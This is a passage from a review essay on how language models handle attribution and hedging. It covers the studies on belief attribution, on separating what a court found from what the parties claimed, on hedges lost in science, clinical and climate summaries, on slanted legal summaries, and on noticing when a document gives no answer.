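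Some of that collapse comes from how the answers are scored. FactBank identifies each source by a single word ("Inc." for Trurit), and Murzaku and Rambow had GPT-4o convert the models' answers to this format. Without the conversion, R1's nested score would have been 17.5. But when they used the correct source names to guide the conversion, the score rose only to 27.1, so naming conventions explain little of what remains. Another convention may matter more. If Mary said that something will happen, FactBank's annotators mark the event as unknown even from Mary's point of view, because it is in the future. A model that treats Mary as committed to her own prediction is therefore scored as wrong, though many readers would agree with the model's answer.

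The largest group of R1's nested errors, 123 out of 326, involved the wrong source. Murzaku and Rambow describe the usual mistake as naming the author instead of the quoted source, which treats a party's claim as the author's own. Yet their breakdown lists the author as the correct answer in 50 of those cases, which would be the opposite error of attributing the author's own statement to someone else. This makes it hard to tell which error models make more often. Nobody had reported nested scores on FactBank before, so there is no specialised system to compare the models with. All seven models date from early 2025 or before.

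### Beliefs that are false

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) made the task much easier by naming the speaker and asking only whether that speaker holds the belief. Its test, KaBLE, puts each of 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history and medicine into 13 question templates. Half the sentences are true, and half were altered to make them false. Some templates ask whether the sentence is true. Others state a belief and ask about it, as in "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" Some are about a third person, James or Mary, and some stack one person's knowledge on another's, as in "James knows that Mary knows X".

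If a user says they believe X and asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Suzgun and colleagues tested 15 models and found that they answered correctly 92.1% of the time when the user's belief was true and 54.4% when it was false. Models did better with other people's false beliefs, at 80.7%. In many of the wrong answers, the models corrected the user's facts without answering the question.

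The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24 models. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer models recognised a third person's false belief 95% of the time but the user's own false belief only 62.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), when a third person's belief was false, accuracy fell by only 1.6% for the newer models and by 15.5% for models from before May 2024.

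The high scores on true beliefs are weaker evidence than they seem. A program that ignored the speaker and only checked whether X was true would get every true belief right and every false one wrong, and R1's results are close to that pattern.

The third-person results matter most for reading documents, because a summariser has to report what a third party, such as a landlord, believes and seldom what the user believes. The newer models were nearly perfect on the third-person tests. A model can still do well on one kind of test and badly on another. R1 had the best nested score on FactBank but acknowledged only about one in seven of the users' false beliefs.

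### Eighteen ways to state a belief

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026) repeated the first-person test on ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 18 expressions of belief. The gap between how well models confirmed a user's belief in true claims and in false ones depended heavily on the wording. It was 28 percentage points with "believe", 49 with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt" it reversed to −14, meaning that models were worse at confirming a user's doubt when the claim was true. A model that checks the claim would behave this way, because a true claim gives the user no good reason to doubt it.

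Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion, meaning that the model answers whether a claim is true when the question is whether the user believes it. They had another model classify 9,000 of the written chains of reasoning, and it labeled about 43% as mainly fact-checking. When the claim was false, the fact-checking chains led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers also added to the prompt a sentence that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows how often the models then confirmed the user's statement when the claim was false.

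| Expression | No added instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four belief verbs, averaged | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

All three added sentences mention "the user's stated belief", so part of the improvement in the last column may come from restating what the question is about. The permissive wording, which allows fact-checking, raised the average for the belief verbs by 8.5 points, and forbidding fact-checking raised it by another 24.

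These results change the explanation for the original finding more than the finding itself. The title of the published KaBLE paper, which says that language models "cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact", is too strong for most of these ten models, because adding one sentence to the prompt removes more than half of their errors with the belief verbs. Some models made almost no errors to begin with. With "believe" and no added instruction, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs and Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93%. The more recent Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33%, which rose to 96% when the prompt forbade fact-checking.

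However, the right answer to every question in this experiment is yes, so an instruction that only made models more likely to agree would produce the same improvement. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the letter A but not a preference for the word "yes". They suggest that future work use questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" They tested no closed models. They also did not retest R1, so its 14.4% may have another cause.

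Someone who asks a model to summarise a dispute could reasonably use the same instruction, telling it to report each side's claims without checking them. Whether this would help is uncertain, because none of the 18 expressions resembles "alleges" or "submits". The closest to the language of litigation are "was told" and "read online".

### Facts that a court has established

Criminologists who study verdicts need to know what the court found the offender did, which may differ from what the prosecutor alleged. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) tried to extract these findings from Slovak criminal verdicts. A conviction normally contains one authoritative passage describing the offender's behaviour, and they wanted Gemini 2.0 Flash to copy out only that passage.

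Their first prompts described in general terms what a factual statement is, and the results were too unreliable to use. The researchers give no figures for these attempts. The prompt that worked was about 10,500 characters long, more than twice the length of an average verdict. It contained examples, a definition of the output, and above all the phrases that usually come just before and after the passage, such as "is found guilty that" and "therefore". With this prompt, Gemini extracted a passage from 98.75% of 400 test verdicts. In 91.75% of them, the extracted text differed from the passage law students had marked by no more than 5% of its characters.

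These figures are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Bendová and colleagues also wrote a program that searches only for typical phrases and for the words, printed with spaces between their letters, that Slovak courts put between sections. It extracted a passage from 97% of the verdicts and matched the students on 89.5%. The researchers say the markers turn a problem of understanding content into one of recognising patterns. The experiment shows that a model can find what a court established if the court signposts it and the prompt describes the signposts, but not whether the model could recognise an established fact by its role in the judgment.

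Gemini failed on 12% of a further 200 verdicts, which Bendová and colleagues chose because they expected them to be difficult. In nearly all of these cases, the passage took a form that the prompt didn't cover, and Gemini marked it as not found. This kind of failure is fairly safe because a researcher can see the gap and fill it by hand. If Gemini had returned the prosecutor's version instead, the researcher would have had no warning.

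### Judgments with several voices

In other courts the boundaries are much less clear. Sheth, Spanakis and van Dijck (2026), in *It Depends on the Task*, had two legal experts label the sentences of 100 Dutch decisions as facts, submissions (the parties' positions and procedural steps), the court's reasoning, its decision, or none of these. According to one sentence, from a dispute over an unpaid loan, a forced sale of the borrower's home would "constitute abuse of enforcement authority". The sentence reads like a legal conclusion and names no speaker, but it comes just before "The court rules as follows", and the experts labelled it a submission.

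A summariser that missed this boundary would attribute to the court an argument that is presumably the borrower's. Auditors have found commercial legal research tools confusing litigants with courts in this way. KaBLE contains no sentence like this one, because every KaBLE question about belief identifies the believer by name or pronoun.

The best system that Sheth and colleagues tried was RobBERT, a small Dutch-language model that they fine-tuned on the labelled sentences. Its macro F1 was 0.67, and adding information about the section heading raised it only to 0.68. It beat three prompted language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The experts agreed closely on a separate set of decisions (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.87), so the labels are not hopelessly subjective. Sheth and colleagues did not test any leading models, which would probably do better.

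Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HKJudge*, met the same difficulty when they labelled some 4,000 criminal judgments from Hong Kong. A party's argument and a judge's reasoning can use much the same words, so the label tends to depend on who is speaking. Appeal judgments add another speaker, the lower court, because the judges repeat its facts and reasoning before giving their own.

Even when a sentence names the speaker, it may be unclear whose claim it reports. Xuan and colleagues quote a sentence in which a Mr Wu, apparently the defence lawyer, "accepted" that the defendant had caused a witness to lose property. This may have been an admission on the defendant's behalf or only counsel's assertion, depending partly on whether Mr Wu had authority to bind his client. Trained annotators struggled with such cases and passed them to senior experts.

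Surrounding text helps models as well as people. *LegalSeg* (2025), a collection of Indian judgments, labels the petitioner's arguments, the respondent's arguments and the court's reasoning separately. Sheth and colleagues report that models that used the wider context consistently did better on it than models that read one sentence at a time.

A program that reacts to legal language regardless of who used it can wrongly conclude that a court applied the law. The system in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a French project, looks for passages in which a court applies an article of a statute without citing it. In 37 of its 66 false alarms, the article's language was present but the court had not applied the article. Often the words came from a party's claim or a clause in a contract. The human annotators had disagreed about 28 of those 37 passages, so many of them were hard for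 lawyers too.

Models make a similar mistake when they write freely. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of how models answer journalists' questions about documents, calls it "attribution drift". A news article would quote someone's concerns, and the model would repeat them as its own assertions.

### A summary that reversed the Supreme Court

*TriBench-Ko* comes closer to the real task, because in its summarisation items the model reads the full text of a Korean judgment and says whether a statement about it is true. The benchmark has 1,414 true-or-false items covering summaries, precedents, legal issues and evidence. An annotator wrote the false statements, each with a particular kind of error, and three attorneys reviewed them. GPT-5.4 had the highest average macro F1 of the 13 models, at 0.835, and it scored 0.933 on the items that test for invented content.

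In one case, the Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because a party had lacked the capacity to make decisions. The Court rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. In the false summary, the Supreme Court upheld that reasoning, and capacity was reduced to something like a fixed IQ threshold. The Korean model A.X 3.1 Light accepted this summary. Disputes about capacity do involve such concepts, so a reader who had not seen the judgment would have had little reason to doubt it.

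The example is alarming, but it is weak evidence about good models because A.X 3.1 Light came last, with a macro F1 of 0.342. A program that gave the same answer to every item would score about 0.333 if true and false statements were equally common, so A.X may have been accepting almost every statement.

Qwen3.5-9B, which came third, made a more worrying mistake. It accepted a summary of the same case that correctly reported the contract as void but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court. Someone who relied on that summary would learn the outcome but not that the two courts had reasoned differently. However, an incomplete summary need not contain a false statement, so a model might reasonably call it true. This may partly explain why items with omissions had the lowest average score in the benchmark, 0.450.

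*TriBench-Ko* has no separate category for attributing a statement to the wrong court or party, so it reports no rate for that error. Other benchmarks avoid the problem. For example, *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives models the court's findings of fact in a separate section.

### From single sentences to whole judgments

Three of the ten models that Nguyen and Salim tested also have scores on *TriBench-Ko*, which allows a rough check on whether one test predicts the other. The belief scores are for the verb "believe" with no added instruction.

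| Model | False beliefs confirmed (%) | *TriBench-Ko*, average macro F1 | *TriBench-Ko*, invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 91 | 0.629 | 0.682 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 0.386 | 0.378 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 35 | 0.771 | 0.889 |

The model that was worst at confirming false beliefs was best at judging statements about Korean cases. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, and Llama's low score may reflect weak Korean. Still, a habit of checking claims could plausibly explain the reversal, because KaBLE penalises a model for checking a claim when it should only report who believes it, whereas *TriBench-Ko* rewards a model for checking a statement against a text.

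FactBank's task is closer to reading a judgment, because the model must find the speakers and keep their views apart from the author's. The low nested scores are therefore a reason for caution, though they are dated. Good results on single sentences are less reassuring, because judgments like the Dutch one leave out the words that make single sentences easy.

A claim's status can also change over the course of a judgment, and a label on a single sentence cannot record that change. Suppose that Hale's judges had set out the landlord's remark about letters in paragraph 5, described the other tenants' evidence in paragraph 20, and written in paragraph 40, "We accept the landlord's account." A model would still be right to label the remark in paragraph 5 as a party claim. But a summary that reported the practice only as the landlord's claim would be wrong, because the court had adopted it as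 a finding.

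## Experiments on what summaries and rewrites keep

A model that recognises a hedge may still lose it when it writes. Researchers test this by asking models to summarise or rewrite a document, then comparing the result with the original. The models nearly always change the strength or scope of some claims, more often making them stronger or broader than weaker. The rate of such changes is much less certain, because it depends heavily on what researchers count as a change. Instructions to preserve hedges help but don't solve the problem.

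### Broader claims in summaries of research papers

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, testing the newest in March 2025. Most were of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of broad claim about a study's results. A generic applies a result to a whole category without saying how many members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense claim extends a result beyond the people studied. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. An action-guiding claim recommends something, such as a diet that doctors should consider.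 They counted an overgeneralisation when a summary contained a broad claim and the original contained none. They did not check whether the broader claim was true, since someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the source says.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim. The table shows how many percentage points higher that share was among the summaries. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

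| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

The paper's headline range of 26–73% covers ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek under all the prompts. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, but the trend was uneven. Llama got worse, going from 31 points in version 2 to 69 in version 3.3, while DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 (21 points) both did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo with the plain prompt.

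The accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may resemble what happens when people are told not to think of a pink elephant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, improved with the same prompt.

For 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of containing a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for instance, that ratio would put the models at about 76%, so broad claims would be about twice as common, not five times. The comparison leaves out Claude. The human writers were also experts addressing other experts, and press officers might have made broad claims more often.

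The coding also makes the results look more alarming than they are. Under every prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries from the four older models exactly matches the number that changed past tense to present, so a change of tense was enough to count as overgeneralising. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" when summarising an abstract that linked bariatric surgery to less cancer among adults with obesity. The summary kept the population and the comparison, so few readers would be misled.

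Other examples are more serious. A trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. This omits the dose, the period and the placebo, and adds a claim about safety that isn't in the quoted conclusion. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo also replaced a more specific claim with a generic one in 51 of 200 summaries.

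In the survey *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated generic scientific claims higher than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, whereas the human respondents disliked them. Models may drop the details that limit a claim because they rate the general version as just as credible, but the survey does not show that this is the cause.

### Newer models and stronger claims

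Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, come closest to repeating this work on 2026 models, but they measure how certain a claim sounds, not how broad it is. They gave models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for newspaper readers (the scientific findings) or patients (the radiology reports).

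GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with its original, without being told which was which, and judged which expressed more certainty. Even a slight difference counted as a distortion. Belem and colleagues also asked 129 people to judge some of the pairs. The people agreed with one another only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-5.4 mini's judgments were closer to their consensus than the average person's were. How certain a sentence sounds depends partly on the reader, so small differences between models mean little.

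The table gives results for the largest model they tested from each of three companies, as percentages of all rewrites.

| Model | News version, certainty changed | News version, certainty raised | Radiology paraphrase, certainty changed | Radiology paraphrase, certainty raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 19.0 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 27.4 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 18.6 | 15.5 |

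Real news reports of the same findings differed from the original in certainty 23.9% of the time. The journalists were not doing the same task as the models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the models were not just copying the habits of science journalism.

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in its news versions about twice as often as it raised it. Most of the other models mainly raised it, especially when the original was tentative. Four of the five models in the main experiment raised certainty in 50–75% of the least certain scientific sentences and lowered it in only 20–50% of the most certain ones.

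Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The increase matters for a hospital where one program summarises a note and another rewrites the summary for the patient. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

Belem and colleagues also tested the models on 500 whole abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims that the judge could match to the original, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This supports the direction Peters and Chin-Yee found, although nobody has checked the judge as thoroughly on whole documents as on sentences.

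The two studies reached different conclusions about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found 9–20% more distortion at temperature 0 than at their usual setting, mostly toward greater certainty. Both findings could be right, since a low temperature might preserve the past tense while removing hedges. Adjusting the temperature is therefore not a reliable way to preserve both.

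In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people wrote in 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar, so the pressure to shorten a text can't fully explain why models drop qualifications.

### From "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia"

A doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" in a clinical note may order another scan, but may go straight to treatment if the hedge "possible" is missing. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether models preserve such hedges in 1,200 documents taken from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports.

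A program searched the documents for pairs of a cue and a target. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia". It found 9,184 pairs and sorted them into five levels.

| Level | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of pneumonia" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely pneumonia" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "cannot exclude pneumonia" | 2,631 |
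| Indeterminate | "unclear" whether it is pneumonia | 467 |
| Not asserted | "evaluate for pneumonia" | 706 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b each summarized every document for the next clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. Each model did both tasks once with a plain prompt and once with a guarded prompt, which told it to use only the source and not to "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements".

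Du and colleagues used five measures. The first is a percentage of all pairs, and the other four are percentages of the pairs whose target the model kept. The ranges cover all three models and both kinds of text.

| Measure | What counts if the note says "possible pneumonia" | Plain prompt | Guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target retained | The new text mentions pneumonia at all | 33–55% | 37–68% |
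| Uncertainty retained | "may be pneumonia" | 34–46% | 43–63% |
| Certainty assertion | "The patient has pneumonia" | 38–45% | 24–40% |
| Partial certainty | "probable pneumonia" | 4–6% | 4–5% |
| Over-hedging | "unclear whether this is pneumonia" | 1–2% | 1–2% |

With the plain prompt, the models turned about two in five of the retained pairs into definite statements and rarely added doubt. Every model did worse in the patient's version than in the clinician's summary, which is worrying because patients are less able to check a diagnosis against the evidence. The new texts still scored well on a standard measure of similarity to the source, so that measure would not have revealed the lost hedges.

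Du and colleagues then asked Gemini directly about 500 of the pairs. Given a short passage and definitions of the five levels, it chose the right level for the target 78.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was best at recognising absence and worst at recognising "possible", which it tended to confuse with neighbouring levels. When ranking five targets by certainty, it got the whole order right 48% of the time.

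Gemini could usually identify a hedge when asked, but with a plain prompt it preserved fewer than half of them in its own writing. Du and colleagues infer that models can recognise uncertainty but don't prioritise preserving it when they aim for short, fluent text. The improvement with the guarded prompt supports this, as does the finding that models can recognise ambiguity without acting on it. But the two tests are not directly comparable, because in the direct test Gemini had to attend to only one target and its score did not depend on whether a program could recognise a reworded hedge.

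### Did the hedges really disappear?

The first weakness of this study is its labels. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs by hand and found that the program had extracted 82% of them correctly. These errors can't explain the main result, because even if every faulty pair counted as a lost hedge, correcting for them would raise the best plain-prompt score only from 46% to about 56%. But they do affect the direct test, where 78% may be close to the best score possible with these labels.

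The second weakness is more serious. About a third of the pairs are plain negations, and the published results do not separate them from hedges. If a note says "no evidence of pneumonia" and the patient's version says the scan "did not show" pneumonia, the meaning is the same, but "did not show" is not one of the study's cues for absence. The full list of cues for "possible" includes "might be" but not "might have", although many people would tell a patient "you might have pneumonia". The paper explains how the researchers searched the new texts for each target but not how they determined its level there. If they used the same cue lists, they would have missed many faithful rewordings, especially in the patients' versions.

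The lists also overlap, with "possible" and "could be" appearing under both "possibly present" and "not asserted". The four outcomes for retained pairs should add up to 100%, but each total is missing between 7% and 16% of the pairs without explanation.

Belem and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on radiology reports from MIMIC, the collection of hospital records that supplied most of the documents in *Possible or Definite?*. When Claude simplified single sentences for patients, its versions differed in certainty 20% of the time. Across whole sections, the figure was 3.4% of matched sentences. Du and colleagues found that Claude's plain-prompt versions for patients did not preserve the certainty level of 66% of retained pairs. The samples differ, and many sentences in whole radiology reports contain no hedge, so the rate for hedges alone is probably well above 3.4%. But word matching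 probably accounts for much of the gap between the two studies.

In both studies, every model except Llama 3.3 shifted clinical text toward certainty more often than away from it. That tendency is reasonably well established, but the claim that models turn two in five uncertain diagnoses into definite ones is not.

### Telling a model to keep the hedges

A user can try to prevent this by adding an instruction. The guarded prompt in *Possible or Definite?* raised the share of retained pairs at the right level by 7 to 19 percentage points, and helped more with summaries for clinicians than versions for patients. It may have worked, unlike the accuracy prompt of Peters and Chin-Yee, because it named the error to avoid.

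Belem and colleagues added three instructions one after another: preserve the meaning, include nothing unsupported, and do not change the certainty. Together they cut the share of news versions that changed the original's certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%, and the share of paraphrases that did so from 50.6% to 40.1%. The bias toward greater certainty remained until the third instruction, which made increases and decreases roughly equally common. Because they balance only on average, someone who reads a single summary can still be misled about how certain the original was.

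An instruction also can't help much if the model has not read the qualification. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. They use "smoothing" to mean drawing a stronger or broader conclusion than the cited documents together justify. In one example, a report called combining three techniques a sure way to keep a model fast, but the cited papers had tested the techniques only separately.

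A judge model scored the smoothing in each conclusion from 1 (none) to 5, with 3 or more counting as material. On one set of research questions, 27% of the conclusions from OpenAI's Sol 5.6 had material smoothing, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures may be too high, because in a check on 73 conclusions, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material smoothing.

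The systems seldom opened the documents they cited. Luna 5.6, another OpenAI model, opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on short extracts from the search results. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents, with and without instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence. The table shows the percentage of conclusions with material smoothing.

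| Condition | Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

Each change helped somewhat, and together they more than halved the rate. The reports also grew longer, so the models were not avoiding errors by saying less. This is the best result for any instruction in these experiments, and it suggests giving the model the whole document and telling it specifically to keep limits and hedges. The judge still marked a quarter of Sonnet 5's conclusions as materially smoothed.

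### Confidence language in climate assessments

Unlike many policy documents, which state uncertainty informally, reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, use fixed terms. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on how the panel works, describes two scales. One expresses confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. The other expresses likelihood, and "unlikely" on this scale means a chance of less than 33%, according to the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025).

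Copying these terms exactly is faithful, but readers may still misunderstand them. The Essex study of more than 4,000 UK residents found that the panel's wording could make people think that scientists are divided or that a prediction is implausible. A summary that says "unlikely (less than a 33% chance)" keeps the panel's term and tells the reader what it means.

A summary that drops confidence labels loses information that is hard to recover. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the confidence label from IPCC statements and asked models to guess it from four options. Without search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for college-educated people who were not climate experts. Most models guessed too high, especially when the true label was "low" or "medium". A model that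 summarises a summary without these labels may therefore overstate the confidence of the original findings.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3% with web search. Lacombe and colleagues credit this to better access to evidence, but the model may have looked up the answers, since the IPCC reports are online with the labels printed next to the statements.

Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, gave models the IPCC's own discussion of the evidence in 612 examples and asked them to assign a confidence level to each conclusion. In one example, the panel had high confidence in a trend in airborne particles recorded in ice cores affected by emissions from the northern mid-latitudes, but low confidence in systematic changes elsewhere. A summary that attached "high confidence" to the whole sentence would overstate the panel's confidence in the second finding. DeepSeek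 R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, were about eight percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at assigning the levels, but had no clear advantage at writing summaries.

Models may also have to put numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods and cancer. For each set, the model picked one of seven words for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. The two answers need not match, because an event can be unlikely even when the prediction has little uncertainty.

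GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching likelihood words to the numbers, and its choices were close to the ranges that experts and the IPCC assign to those words. Most of the smaller models did much worse. On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", even when the prompt supplied the summary statistics.

The low uncertainty scores are partly due to the test. Even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a model could reasonably never choose "completely uncertain", but the scoring penalised models for phrases they didn't use. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, though it is still much better at expressing how likely something is than how certain that estimate is.

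People distort climate findings too, sometimes without removing hedges. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and ten major US and UK news outlets. The news claims shifted toward the severe end of the reports' findings, mainly because writers emphasised the higher figures within a reported range, and to a lesser extent because uncertainty was lost. If a report gives a range of 20 to 60 centimetres and an article says "up to 60 centimetres", the article is accurate but gives a different impression, which a test that looks only for missing hedges would not detect.

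None of these climate studies measures how many of the IPCC's confidence labels remain after a model summarises a passage. That experiment would be fairly easy to run because a program could reliably find the standardised labels.

### Legal summaries written for one side

Lawyers often want a summary that helps their client, rather than the neutral account assumed in the experiments so far. Such a summary can mislead through what it leaves out. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) tested this on 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal cases and half private disputes. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarised each decision four times: with no role, as a judge, and as the lawyer for each side.

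The prompts gave the model different instructions for each role as well as a different job title. As judge, it had to be impartial. As prosecutor, it had to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. As defence lawyer, it had to give arguments supporting the client and reply to likely counterarguments. A one-sided defence summary therefore followed the instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would slant a summary without being told to.

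Other models listed the facts and the pieces of legal reasoning in each decision, labelled each item as favourable or unfavourable to one side, and checked whether each summary included it. Summaries for defence lawyers left out more facts than the neutral ones, even though o1's were about twice as long as those it wrote when given no role. For the criminal cases, the table shows how much more often the summaries included items favourable to the defendant than unfavourable ones, in percentage points, according to GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

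| Summary written for | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 | 4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Judge | 2.6 | 3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Defence lawyer | 1.2 | 4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Readers of a Swiss law blog (by human experts) | 1.2 | 4.1 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

Cho and colleagues see strong and consistent patterns in these figures, but the differences on facts are tiny. On facts, the defence summaries favoured the defendant less than the summaries with no role did, and exactly as much as the experts' blog posts. The reasoning columns fit the expected pattern better, since the defence summaries leaned least against the defendant and the prosecution summaries leaned most.

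Human readers saw a much clearer difference. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases and judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The test included only five criminal cases, but the gap is large. If the defence summaries contained much the same balance of facts, their slant must have come mainly from something else, such as the order of the points, the emphasis or the added replies to the prosecution.

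The inclusion counts don't measure whether a summary changed the standing of what it included. Cho and colleagues left changes in hedging and certainty to later research, and did not measure whether a defence summary presented a rejected argument as the court's own view. Suppose a lawyer for another tenant asked a model for a summary of Hale's case. The model could open with the manager's reply, change "may show" to "showed", and leave out the question about unopened emails. The count would record the question as missing and the altered sentence about the reply as included.

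## Tests in which the right answer is missing

In most reading tests, the right answer is in the text or among the options, but a real document may not answer the reader's question. If a tenant asks a model what the opinion in Hale's case says about notice by fax, the model should reply that the opinion doesn't mention faxes. Researchers test for this kind of reply by removing the right answer from a list of options, or by withholding facts that a decision needs, and checking whether the model says that something is missing.

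Models often pick an answer even when the right one is missing. Telling them that it may be missing helps a lot, but it usually also makes them decline some questions they could have answered. A fair test therefore has to count both wrong picks, where the model answers although no right answer is offered, and false abstentions, where it declines although the right answer is there. Neither rate means much by itself, since a model that always abstained would never make a wrong pick.

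### Silent documents

SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading test with questions that look answerable from a passage but are not, is an early test of this kind. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that people had to write these questions by hand, which makes such tests slow to produce.

Koreeda and Manning (2021) annotated 607 contracts for *ContractNLI*, in which a model has to say whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. One statement is that some obligations may survive the end of the agreement. According to *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), many contracts don't mention some of the statements because every contract comes with the same 17. The test therefore includes unanswerable questions that nobody had to invent.

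In September 2026, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) tested ten models on the 123 test contracts, where "not mentioned" is the right label for 43% of the statements. Overall accuracy ranged from 74% to 83%. A follow-up used one statement from each of 93 contracts and broke the results down by label. Jev, a decision model TypeSafe released that month, got 92% of the contradicted statements right but only 60% of those the contract didn't mention. Claude Sonnet 5 was weaker on the contradicted statements, getting 66% of them right and 85% of the unmentioned ones.

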